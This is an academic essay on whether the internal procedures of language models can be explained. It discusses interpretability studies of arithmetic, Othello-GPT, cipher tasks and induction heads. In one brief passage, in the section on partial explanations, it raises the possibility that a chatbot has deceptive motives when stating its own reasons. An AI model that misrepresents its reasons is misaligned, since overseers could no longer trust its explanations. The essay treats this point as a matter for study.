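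One difference between partial heuristics and an algorithm is how long the description would have to be. A network could add numbers up to 99 by sorting them into ranges of five, so that anything from 35 to 39 counts as 37, and storing a rough sum for each pair of ranges. These sums are never off by more than 4, so a table of last digits is enough to find the exact answer. There are 20 ranges, which make 400 pairs. For numbers up to 999, there would be 200 ranges and 40,000 pairs. Column addition needs only the 100 sums of two digits and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers are.

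The real models fall between a full list of answers and a compact rule. The problems for Llama3-8B include about half a million sums, and it relies mainly on about 3,200 neurons to solve them, so it evidently has not stored each sum separately. But thousands of overlapping rules are still far more than a person could keep in mind.

The difference also affects how well a model should handle new problems. Column addition works for longer numbers without new learning, whereas a rule about answers between 150 and 180 does not help with an answer of 15,800. A model may also need different rules when the same sum appears in words. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines this by comparing the neurons involved when problems appear as symbols, text and code.

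Errors within the familiar range are harder to interpret. In Llama3-8B, more of the neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected it to fail on problems that too few rules covered. The neurons for the failed problems gave slightly less total support to the right answer, because they either did not respond when they should have or raised its score too little. An imprecise general procedure could fail in a similar way.

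Damaging whatever computes the last digit of 36 + 59 could be a more decisive test. If the model uses a table, it should then get other sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9 wrong, but not sums such as 32 + 54. If it uses one general turning operation, it should get worse at all sums. A developer trying to correct the model's mistakes would need to know which it uses, because repairing one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged.

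Models may have learned heuristics because of how they read numbers. A model that reads 226 as one token does not receive its digits separately, which makes column addition difficult. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read one digit at a time might work differently, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such models need further steps to put the digits together. *Addition in Four Movements* cites studies of other models that found separate steps for adding columns and passing on the carry, as well as attention heads that route carries. The case for heuristics in addition is therefore strongest for models that read short numbers as single tokens.

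Researchers can also train a model on the general procedure directly. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) reports that multiplication is particularly hard for language models to learn, and proposes training them on the separate sub-tasks and then prompting them to follow the steps in order. Success with this method would show that a model can learn to carry out a procedure people give it, but not that models discover such procedures from ordinary text.

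### Parallel mechanisms and machine understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use findings like these to argue that models can understand some things, though differently from people. They define understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three kinds. In conceptual understanding, a model has one internal feature for the many ways of referring to a thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In state-of-the-world understanding, the model connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. In principled understanding, it replaces separate facts with a procedure that gives the right output for a whole class of cases.

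According to Beckmann and Queloz, a model that develops general procedures can still use memorised text and heuristics alongside them. They therefore think we should ask which mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, and that it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand.

One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Its activations record which squares hold the current player's discs and which hold the opponent's. When researchers altered this record, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Near the end of a game, however, the model seemed to rely on the record less, and the researchers suspected that simpler heuristics become good enough once few squares are left. Nikankin and colleagues cite other work that found many heuristics in a model trained to predict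 legal moves. The two findings are compatible, since a model could use heuristics to work out the state of the board and then use that state to select a move.

This mixture affects how far we can trust a model, because even after a hundred right answers it may use a different mechanism on the next problem.

Beckmann and Queloz's clearest case of principled understanding is the modular-addition network, which compressed its training examples into one procedure. They also count ordinary addition in large models as evidence of principled understanding, because all three studies found calculations with remainders, such as the last digit. That seems too generous, since their own standard requires a procedure that gives correct outputs for an entire class of inputs, and Pythia-6.9B gets almost a quarter of two-digit sums wrong. The last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to the standard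 than the rough estimate does, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always gives a sum ending in 5. But if the model has learned each pair of digits separately, that path is a short table of facts without the principle that connects them.

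## The view that the learned procedure may be beyond human understanding

The arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B are easy to understand one at a time, but there are too many to keep in mind at once. People who hold the fourth view suspect that much of what language models do is at least this hard to follow, in which case the Principle of Explanatory Optimism would be false.

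Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that it is only an assumption that models reason by specific processes people could grasp. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which also consist of huge numbers of interacting parts. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

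Doubts of this kind often run together three different claims:

- No algorithm exists above the level of the weights. The network's full arithmetic is the simplest accurate account of what it does.
- An algorithm exists above that level, but it is too long for a person to grasp.
- An algorithm exists, and may even be short, but it uses concepts that people lack.

If no description of the learned procedure is simpler than the weights, researchers are wasting their time looking for an algorithm. If the algorithm is merely long, they can divide it among themselves or use computers to search it. If it uses unfamiliar concepts, they can try to learn those concepts.

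### Nothing simpler than the weights

In 1977, before he proposed his three levels, Marr distinguished two types of theory. Type 1 theories cover abilities that scientists can explain by analysing the task systematically. Type 2 theories cover abilities that come from many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, puts deep neural networks in the second group, along with human beings. A computer can carry out every step of a network's arithmetic, but a list of these steps doesn't show what each part of the network contributes to the answer.

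One argument for this view is that machine learning can find solutions no engineer would consider. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) claims that nobody can know which algorithm a deep neural network implements, because the algorithm develops autonomously during training. That conclusion is too strong. The modular-addition network also developed its algorithm during training, and Nanda and colleagues worked it out. A method that is hard to think of can still be easy to follow once someone has found it. Few engineers would have chosen to add numbers by turning around a circle, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can check that it works.

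A better argument is that the parts of a network interact, so we can't understand them one at a time. Páez explains in *Axe the X in XAI* that we can consider each input's effect separately in a linear system, but in a nonlinear one the effect of changing an input depends on the others. Networks also use the same neuron for several unrelated things, so its role on one prompt may be a poor guide to its role on another. However, Nikankin and colleagues could individually describe most of the 3,200 neurons that matter most for an operation in Llama3-8B. If the effect of each of these neurons had depended on all the others, a description would have had to cover over five million pairs, and larger groups as well.

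To support the claim that nothing simpler exists, researchers would have to show that no description with fewer quantities predicts the effects of intervening on the network. A single description that does so refutes the claim for the behaviour it describes. Nanda and colleagues found one when they replaced most of their network's MLP neurons with formulas and its accuracy did not change.

Evidence from larger networks also counts against the claim in its strictest form. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, reports that engineers can remove 95% of the weights from some networks with only a small loss of performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves point out that removing entire layers often changes a model's behaviour very little. Both findings suggest that many details of the weights make little difference to what a model does, though neither reveals an algorithm.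 Some behaviours may still have no simpler description, but this would be very hard to establish, because a failed search might only mean that researchers had tried the wrong descriptions.

### Too long to grasp

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could compress a model into such an explanation, which would be about a billion times smaller. If this were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

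The modular-addition network fits this argument, since a pocket calculator could replace it. The comparison of file sizes is less convincing for language models, because many of their weights probably store facts, such as who owns Beats Music. A person can explain how to look up a fact in an encyclopedia without reciting the entries. Similarly, a paragraph can't explain everything a model does, but it might explain how the model does one kind of task. Hinton's remark is evidence that no rules for spotting pedestrians are as simple as engineers once hoped, but it doesn't show how long the rules would have to be.

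Hendrycks and Hiscott also hold that complexity makes AI systems more powerful but less transparent. Crook and Kästner, in a paper on neural networks in neuroscience, deny that there is a fundamental trade-off between how well a model predicts and how much understanding it can give. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 support this view to some extent, because a researcher was able to rebuild the circuit by hand from a short description.

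Rare cases are a more serious problem. A short explanation has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott fear that it will leave out the unusual situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. These are often the situations in which an AI system is dangerous. Søgaard compares the problem to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where half a page has to omit more than a full page does. In Søgaard's terms, we are looking for a substitute $g$ for the network $f$ that minimises

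$$\text{discrepancy}(f, g) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(g)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much we care about brevity. A substitute that matches only the answers of $f$ would not be a how-explanation of it.

The nearest-noun rule for verbs gets longer with every exception researchers add, and it may still fail on rarer sentences. Researchers could measure how much longer a description must get for each gain in accuracy on new, unusual sentences. If the length levels off, people may be able to understand the procedure. If it keeps growing however researchers describe the model, that would be good evidence that the procedure is too long for people to understand.

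Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. The researchers spent months identifying a group of neurons involved in one task, but these neurons worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Such a result is hard to interpret because the full procedure may have many more parts, or the researchers may have described a small procedure incorrectly.

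### Is size the only obstacle?

Søgaard gives the most systematic argument that length is what makes networks hard to understand. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its weights, a concept close to what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity.

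People have blamed five properties of neural networks for making them opaque. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a simple model that people can understand and checking whether the model becomes opaque. These simple models include a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which combines a separate probability for each feature of the input.

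| Property | Søgaard's example | What becomes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Size (very many weights) | A Naive Bayes classifier with millions of weights | Inference |
| Continuity (values on a continuous scale) | A small Naive Bayes classifier | Neither |
| Nonlinearity (the output is not a weighted sum of the inputs) | A small decision tree | Neither |
| Instrumentality (internal quantities with no set meaning) | A small decision tree that uses a compound quantity such as mass | Neither |
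| Incrementality (training on small batches in sequence) | A network with only two weights | Training |

Søgaard uses a Naive Bayes classifier that sorts film reviews to illustrate how size can hinder understanding. We can look at the classifier's weights one by one, and if a review contains four positive words and two negative ones, we can say that the four outweigh the two. But for a very long review, we would have to weigh more words than we can remember.

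He also argues that nonlinear steps are not difficult in themselves. Suppose a network takes a number $x$. If $x$ is over 30, the network triples it and adds 4, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the result is over 15, the network multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. The output is $x$ if $x$ is no more than 15, $4x+3$ if $x$ is between 15 and 30, and $12x+19$ if $x$ is over 30. Longer chains of steps are harder to understand, but Søgaard attributes this to their size.

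The example also suggests that nonlinearity makes size a bigger problem. In a linear model with twenty weights, we can check each weight's contribution in turn, but twenty on-off steps can combine in over a million ways. Søgaard responds to worries about such interactions by saying that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque. That is evidence that a network has to be large to be opaque, but two large networks could still differ greatly in how hard they are to understand.

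Zerilli describes this difference by calling a system fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can at least inspect it piece by piece. He considers large linear models intelligible but not fathomable, and deep networks neither. Søgaard objects that linearity is the wrong criterion, because anyone can understand a nonlinear rule that reports "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Søgaard is right about the rule, but the distinction is still useful if it depends on whether people can understand the parts separately.

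*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) counts the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, even though it might overwhelm a developer. Programmers can repair one part of Linux without thinking about the rest, because other programmers wrote it in parts with limited connections. Nobody arranged a language model's procedure in this way. A long procedure is therefore beyond human understanding only if people also cannot divide it into parts to study separately. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot explain it by inspecting it, which is a weaker condition. Experts would not have been able to explain the modular-addition network by inspection either, before Nanda and colleagues analysed it.

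### Concepts that people lack

A procedure might be short and still make no sense to people. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, notes that AI has become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that the patterns involved are often hard for humans to understand. He treats this as a problem that interpretability research can help solve.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are less hopeful. They discuss sparse autoencoders, a technique that re-describes a network's activations using a small number of active units, in the hope that each unit will stand for one recognisable thing. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind said they were giving this work lower priority after disappointing results. For example, the technique had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that the network may spread some concepts too widely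 for the technique to find, or that its operations may not rest on neat human concepts at all. Only the second explanation would support the claim about missing concepts, and the result does not favour it over the first.

They also describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT. The researchers looked for the sentences that activated a certain neuron most strongly and found a convincing pattern. In a different collection of texts, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded most strongly to another kind of sentence. Both kinds may fall under a concept for which we have no word, or the neuron may have two unrelated functions.

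Søgaard doubts that unnamed internal quantities are a separate obstacle. Physicists routinely combine quantities into one, as when they multiply volume by density to get mass. We can likewise name the result when a network combines two or three familiar quantities, but when it combines thousands, the obstacle is again size.

But the length of a description depends on which concepts the describer has. The rule "agree with the grammatical subject" is short for anyone who knows what a subject is, but someone without that concept would have to list exceptions about nouns after "to", nouns in relative clauses and so on, perhaps without end. Similarly, someone who had never heard of sines and cosines might describe the modular-addition network by listing every sum. A procedure that seems too long to grasp may therefore become understandable once people have a better concept for it. Until then,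 it could still guide the model's behaviour as tacit knowledge in Budding's sense.

Scientists have often acquired new concepts of this kind, and their standards for what makes sense have changed too. Páez cites the philosopher Henk de Regt's example of gravity. In the seventeenth century, the accepted view was that mechanics was intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact. After Newton's theory succeeded, action at a distance became the model of an intelligible explanation. Such cases are a reason not to call a concept incomprehensible just because nobody understands it today. They are weaker evidence about networks, because people devised Newton's theory.

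An experiment could help distinguish concepts that are new to people from concepts they cannot understand. Researchers would look for an internal state that has stable effects but fits no existing label, name it, and train people on examples of when it becomes active. If people learn to predict its activity and effects on new prompts, the concept was merely new. If they still do no better than chance after long training, while a simple program can predict the state well, that would be evidence that the concept is beyond them.

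### An explanation that nobody can follow

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reject the idea that a network can be too complex to explain. If a steel ball rolls across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it, we can explain this with a law about magnets and iron. We could replace that law with several detailed laws about forces, friction and motion. The explanation would be harder to understand, but the ball's movement would still follow from it. They conclude that adding complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable.

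They apply this to an 18-layer network that assesses the density of breast tissue in X-ray images. The network's classification of an image can be deduced from a list of all its weights and connections, together with the numbers that represent the image. On their account, this list already explains the classification, and its complexity only makes the explanation harder to understand. They see interpretation as turning this explanation into one that we can understand better.

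Páez replies that this thesis is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever states produced the output, whether or not anyone knows them, and false if an explanation has to be a true description that someone can give. He argues that nobody can verify which setting of the weights produced the output, because many different settings would perform equally well. He adds that the kind of explanation Erasmus and colleagues have in mind needs general laws, but a list of weights is only a collection of particular facts.

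The objection about verification does not work for a model's developers, because they can read the final weights even though training could have produced others. The objection about laws is stronger, but it applies mainly to one theory of explanation. Páez himself says an account like Woodward's would suit networks better. He also holds that talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy, because the process is mathematical. But a running model is also a physical process, and interventions such as swapping "Texas" for "California" change its output.

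A complete record of every activation and operation is a how-explanation because it gives all the steps from input to output, even though people cannot interpret it. For the input "The keys to the cabinet", the record would end with a high probability for "are", and its billions of numbers would include whatever caused that result. But a reader could not tell from them whether "keys" mattered more than "cabinet", or predict what the model would output after "Alice and Bob".

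With a computer, the reader could change one number in the record, run the rest again and see what happens, but the computer would be working out the result. Páez adopts the view of the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski that understanding something means being able to tell what would happen if things were different. A person who has to rerun the network to answer every such question does not have this ability to any useful degree. Zerilli similarly notes that someone could simulate a system and predict its behaviour with high confidence, yet be no closer to understanding why it behaves as it does.

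### Explanations that leave most of the procedure out

Even if nobody can follow the whole procedure, people may still want to know whether a particular decision was justified. Zerilli argues that they often don't need a complete explanation for this, because we don't ask for one from each other. When a town council bans tall buildings, for example, it is enough to hear that the council wants to protect local recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary. We don't need to examine the councillors' brains. Søgaard adds that humans are opaque too. A doctor who has only seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows might let eyebrows affect her diagnosis without knowing it.

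Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested predicting a chess computer by treating it as if it wanted to win and knew the rules. Zerilli argues that we can do something similar with a network that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. If it behaves as if it "believed" that offenders over 21 whose crimes rank above 8 on a scale of seriousness are high-risk, we could predict a low score for an 18-year-old with a category 7 offence. Such an explanation is good enough if it is brief and predicts the system at least as well as people's stated reasons predict people. It may leave out a great deal. Zerilli cites a risk-assessment tool, apparently not a neural network, that used 137 variables but whose results could be predicted from as few as two, age and number of previous convictions.

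This is a good defence of simple explanations for people who want to challenge a decision. If the network associated high risk with a prisoner's ethnic background, knowing that could be enough for a legal complaint. But Zerilli accepts that these explanations may not match the network's internal states, so they are not how-explanations and would not help a developer find what to repair. They are also likely to fail in the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. Zerilli also assumes that the systems in question, which are networks trained to classify cases, are too simple to have deceptive motives. That assumption would need a separate defence for a chatbot that can state its own reasons.

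Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a different compromise, called representation engineering, which looks inside the model. Researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. This can change how the model behaves even if no one knows the steps it takes to reach an answer.

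## The view that the training task and data explain more than the internal steps

People may be able to explain much of what a language model does by the problem it was trained to solve and the text it learned from, even if nobody can follow its internal steps. Supporters of the fifth view think these why-explanations are often more informative than how-explanations, even when researchers can trace the steps. The view has a practical advantage because, as Ku and colleagues point out, people wrote the training objective themselves and can reason from something they understand to behaviour they don't. The data are harder to examine because many companies do not publish them.

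### Understanding the recipe

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that we understand a network best through its objective, architecture and learning rule. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who can say how the trained network, with its millions of weights, tells a cat from a dog.

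Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding standard for a useful description of a trained network. Programmers should be able to use the description to write a working network without any training. Tic-tac-toe has a description that meets a similar standard. It can be played in 255,168 different ways, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long written instructional books about Go without finding such rules. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that any short list would leave out much that could still improve a player's game.

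They explain the difference by saying that some parts of the world are complicated and a good network has to reflect them. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No principle connects these facts, so a network can only reproduce them by storing them, and a complete summary of its weights could not be short. The training recipe is short because it contains none of these facts. An engineer can also change the recipe to build something new, whereas Lillicrap and Kording consider finished weights of little use beyond the task they already perform. That was truer of the image classifiers of the time than of today's language models, which people can apply to new tasks by changing the prompt.

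The balloon example shows that facts are hard to summarise, but the procedure for using them may still be easy to summarise. The recipe also leaves a lot unexplained. He and colleagues found that models with the same recipe varied in how many attention heads they relied on to choose a name. Nobody could have worked out the circular method of addition from the few lines of code that trained the modular-addition network. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) recommends explaining networks by their task, architecture and training, but concedes that the link from these to the solution a network finds is "typically not rigorous". To make the link more rigorous, supporters of this view need to derive a specific and surprising behaviour from the training task, and then find it.

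### Why a cipher should be easier when the answer is likely

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ask what we should expect of a system trained to predict the next word of Internet text, a task also called autoregression. They borrow their method from biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food. Someone who knew only how the two species live could have predicted the difference.

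The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Moving each letter back by 13 decodes the message. Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding, whether or not the decoded text is a likely thing to say.

A model trained on text has to find the most probable output for its input. By Bayes' rule,

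$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first term on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the coded message fits a proposed answer. The second, the prior, measures how common the proposed answer is as a piece of text. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the likelihood would be zero for every wrong answer, and the prior would make no difference. But a network that learns from statistics rarely estimates a probability as exactly zero.

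One message in the study decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 answered "own" instead of "owl". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model assigns the coded word "bjy" a likelihood of 0.9 if the last word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own", and that "own" is a thousand times more common than "owl" in this position. Then "owl" scores 0.9 and "own" scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the wrong word scores about 11 times higher.

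McCoy and colleagues derive three predictions from this. Models should be more accurate when the right answer is probable text. They should also be more accurate on tasks that often appear in the training data, because more practice makes the likelihoods less noisy. The probability of the input should matter less, since a model that has learned a task can usually apply it to inputs it hasn't seen. McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at Marr's computational level. It is compatible with many different internal steps and doesn't require the network to calculate a likelihood or a prior.

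They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using versions from June 2023 that newer models have long since overtaken. GPT-4's results included these:

| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Ordinary news sentences: 51% | Unlikely words in scrambled order: 13% |
| Decoding other shifts | Shift of 3: 76% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
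| Applying a formula | $\tfrac{9}{5}x + 32$: 33% | $\tfrac{7}{5}x + 31$: 0% |
| Encoding in rot-13 | Probable input: 21% | Improbable input: 11% |

A shift of 3 is common in text about ciphers because Julius Caesar used it. The formula that GPT-4 could sometimes apply is also common, because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Difficulty doesn't easily explain the difference between the shifts, since moving back two places takes less counting than moving back three. Sorting provides a control. McCoy and colleagues estimate that alphabetical order appears in Internet text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but that descending order for numbers appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% ascending, 80% descending).

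The account also predicts what kind of mistakes a model will make. When a model has barely learned a task, it can get little information from the coded message, so its answer should depend mostly on the prior. For example, given a sentence about a doctor of humanities encoded with the rare shift of 10, GPT-4 answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

Some results fit this view less well. Shifts of 13 are by far the most common in the text that McCoy and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that its training data may have contained a different mix of documents. When decoding a shift of 2, GPT-4 also wrote "decryption" where the right word was the far more common "decision". They attribute this to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and so made words about ciphers more likely. That is plausible, but they proposed both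 explanations after seeing the results.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All the models except Gemini 1.0 did notably well at a shift of 13. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests it had a more general method than the others. All five had learned to predict the next word, so the objective alone does not explain why one of them generalised better. McCoy and colleagues accept that other objectives would probably produce similar effects in any system that learns the statistics of text. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for the influence of the data's statistics than for the influence of next-word prediction in particular.

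### Models that reason before they answer

In these earlier experiments, the models had to answer directly. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter words by writing out one letter at a time. GPT-4's accuracy rose from zero on most shifts to an average of 32%. Accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the answer was, and it was again unusually high at a shift of 13.

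The training task does not explain another pattern. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. Because the alphabet wraps around, a shift of 25 can be undone by going back 25 letters or forward one. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models can go in either direction and that each step carries some risk of error. This is a partial how-explanation, and the evidence for it comes entirely from the models' answers.

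When the researchers gave GPT-4 an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, it was almost always right, so its trouble with words did not come from the arithmetic. An example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) suggests a possible source. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, GPT-4o correctly explained that each letter moves back three places, then answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should have been the nonsense string "rakibo". GPT-4o instead gave an English word that starts with the same two letters.

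Developers have since trained models to reason at length. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early one, OpenAI's o1. On the shift cipher, it got 92% of the most probable answers right and 47% of the least probable. It did much better on rare tasks than earlier models had, and often did as well on them as on common tasks, so the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the answers were fairly improbable.

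The number of tokens o1 used to reach an answer can also show that a task is harder for it, even when it almost never gets the task wrong. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of a list of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports newer scores on the words Prabhakar and colleagues assembled. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting and with a simple step-by-step prompt, decoded 98.4% of them across all 25 shifts, so rare shifts were no longer much of an obstacle for that model. But the words all came from the most probable group, so we can't tell from this score whether o3-mini would have done worse on nonsense such as "rakibo".

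It is less clear how much the o1 results support the theory. McCoy and colleagues had reasons to expect either outcome. Training for reasoning might have removed the effects of next-word prediction, or those effects might have survived because o1 had probably also learned to predict text. They conclude that a complete account has to consider every kind of training a model has had. That seems right, but it makes the account easier to fit to any result. A stricter test would specify in advance how far more training for reasoning should narrow the gap between probable and improbable answers.

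### What a model can learn from examples

The training data also determine which regularities a model can pick up. In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch argues that language models perform variational induction, which means varying the circumstances of a phenomenon and observing which changes make a difference. Francis Bacon and John Stuart Mill recommended this kind of induction, and it underlies the experimental method. On this account, training identifies which tokens in a text make a difference to the next one. The result is a vast collection of probabilistic laws that connect ordered combinations of tokens with the token that follows.

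Subject-verb agreement can illustrate the idea. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinets" are both followed by "are", so it makes no difference whether the second noun is singular or plural. "The key to the cabinet" is followed by "is", so it does matter whether the first noun is singular or plural. Nobody has to give the model a hypothesis about grammar. Pietsch contrasts this with proposing a hypothesis and then testing it. He regards what engineers decide in advance, such as the number of layers, as assumptions about the learning process rather than about language.

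Pietsch claims that variational induction can separate necessary relationships from spurious ones, but this depends on the data containing the right variation. The three openings above, for example, do not separate the head noun from the first noun. An experimenter could produce the missing case, but a language model in pretraining is limited to the cases in its text. Similarly, the network in the tank story never received a photograph of a friendly tank under cloud. Pietsch also says little about how a network applies its laws. His description would fit both a large set of heuristics, like those that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic, and a more general procedure.

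### Board games and taxi routes

Zednik's why-questions are hard to answer for language, since nobody can list all the regularities a model might track. They are easier to answer for games and street maps, because researchers know exactly what there is to learn.

Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT, the model trained only on transcripts of games, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Othello has four possible opening moves. When the researchers removed every game that began with one of them from the training data, the model still made almost only legal moves in games with that opening, which it could not have memorised. Changing the model's internal record of the board also changes its moves, so a natural why-explanation is that the moves are legal because the model tracks the board.

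*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed why legal moves alone are weak evidence for such a claim. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, the models almost always proposed a legal turn, and they usually found valid routes between pairs of places that were not paired in the training data. These results seem to suggest that the models had learned the street map.

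The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by the models' routes. It contained streets that do not exist, some of them running in physically impossible directions or passing over other streets. The models often failed to reach their destination when forced to take detours.

A model with a bad map can still predict turns well, because testers usually check one turn at a time. Suppose two routes lead to the same corner, where a taxi may turn left or right. The model predicts a left turn after one route and a right turn after the other. Both predictions are legal, so the model passes. But suppose it also treats the right turn as impossible after the first route and the left turn as impossible after the second. It is then handling one corner as two different places. This does no harm until a closed road forces the taxi to make the turn that the model treats as impossible.

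Vafa and colleagues tested two requirements of a coherent map. If two routes end at the same place, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they end at different places, it should accept at least one continuation after one route that it rejects after the other. Models that scored almost perfectly on single turns did badly on these tests.

Models trained on random routes through the city handled detours much better than models trained on the shortest routes, and models trained on random games of Othello tracked the board more coherently than models trained on championship games. Good drivers and good players rarely make strange but legal choices, so their records contain few examples of what happens after one. We would expect this result on Pietsch's account, since a model can only learn which differences matter if the data include them.

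A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models use the rules underlying their original training data when they learn a new task. The researchers took a transformer that predicted planets' orbits accurately and trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics from the orbits, but its answers implied a law of gravity that made no physical sense. Othello models often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but their wrong boards tended to allow the same next moves as the right ones.

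That last result suggests a narrower why-explanation of the model's play. Training on next moves penalises a model for confusing two boards only if the confusion makes it predict the wrong moves, so it does little to make the model distinguish boards that allow the same moves. Li's interventions are compatible with this, because a record of the board can guide a model's moves without being equally reliable for every square. It would therefore be more accurate to say that the model tracks the features of the board that affect the legal moves than that it tracks the board.

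Here the training task explains a flaw that would look arbitrary to someone who examined only the internal steps. But the explanation came after the experiment. Before these studies, someone who believed the training task was important could just as well have predicted a perfect street map, since a perfect map also leads to perfect predictions.

### Learning a task from the prompt

In-context learning is one of the few behaviours for which researchers have developed both kinds of explanation in detail. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, point out that people discovered it by experimenting with prompts rather than by looking inside models. They compare a language model to an intelligent alien, and suggest that playing cards with it might teach us things that would be hard to learn by dissecting it. They think interpretability research has so far mostly confirmed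 existing hypotheses, but they regard it and prompting as complementary.

The best-known how-explanation comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Anthropic. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorva Quill, and later the word "Zorva" appears again. The model has never encountered the name in training, but it can predict "Quill" in two steps, treating each word as one token:

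1. In an early layer, an attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at "Quill" records that the previous token was "Zorva".
2. At the second "Zorva", a head in a later layer looks for a position whose previous token was "Zorva", finds "Quill" and makes it more likely as the next token.

The head in the second step is an induction head. GPT-2 small uses such heads to detect a repeated name in the indirect-object task. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly early in the training of small models, just when the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Removing the heads made small models worse at this. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. They suggested that some heads also match similar but not identical patterns, which would be necessary for tasks such as translation.

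Accounts of in-context learning as near-optimal prediction start from the task. To predict the next toss of a coin of unknown bias, one needs only the number of heads and tails so far, not their order. Statisticians call such a summary a predictive sufficient statistic. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* argues that the vectors in models trained on next-token prediction should encode summaries of this kind, and reports experiments that look for them in the models' activations. The argument uses the training task to support a claim about what the network encodes, but doesn't address how the network computes it.

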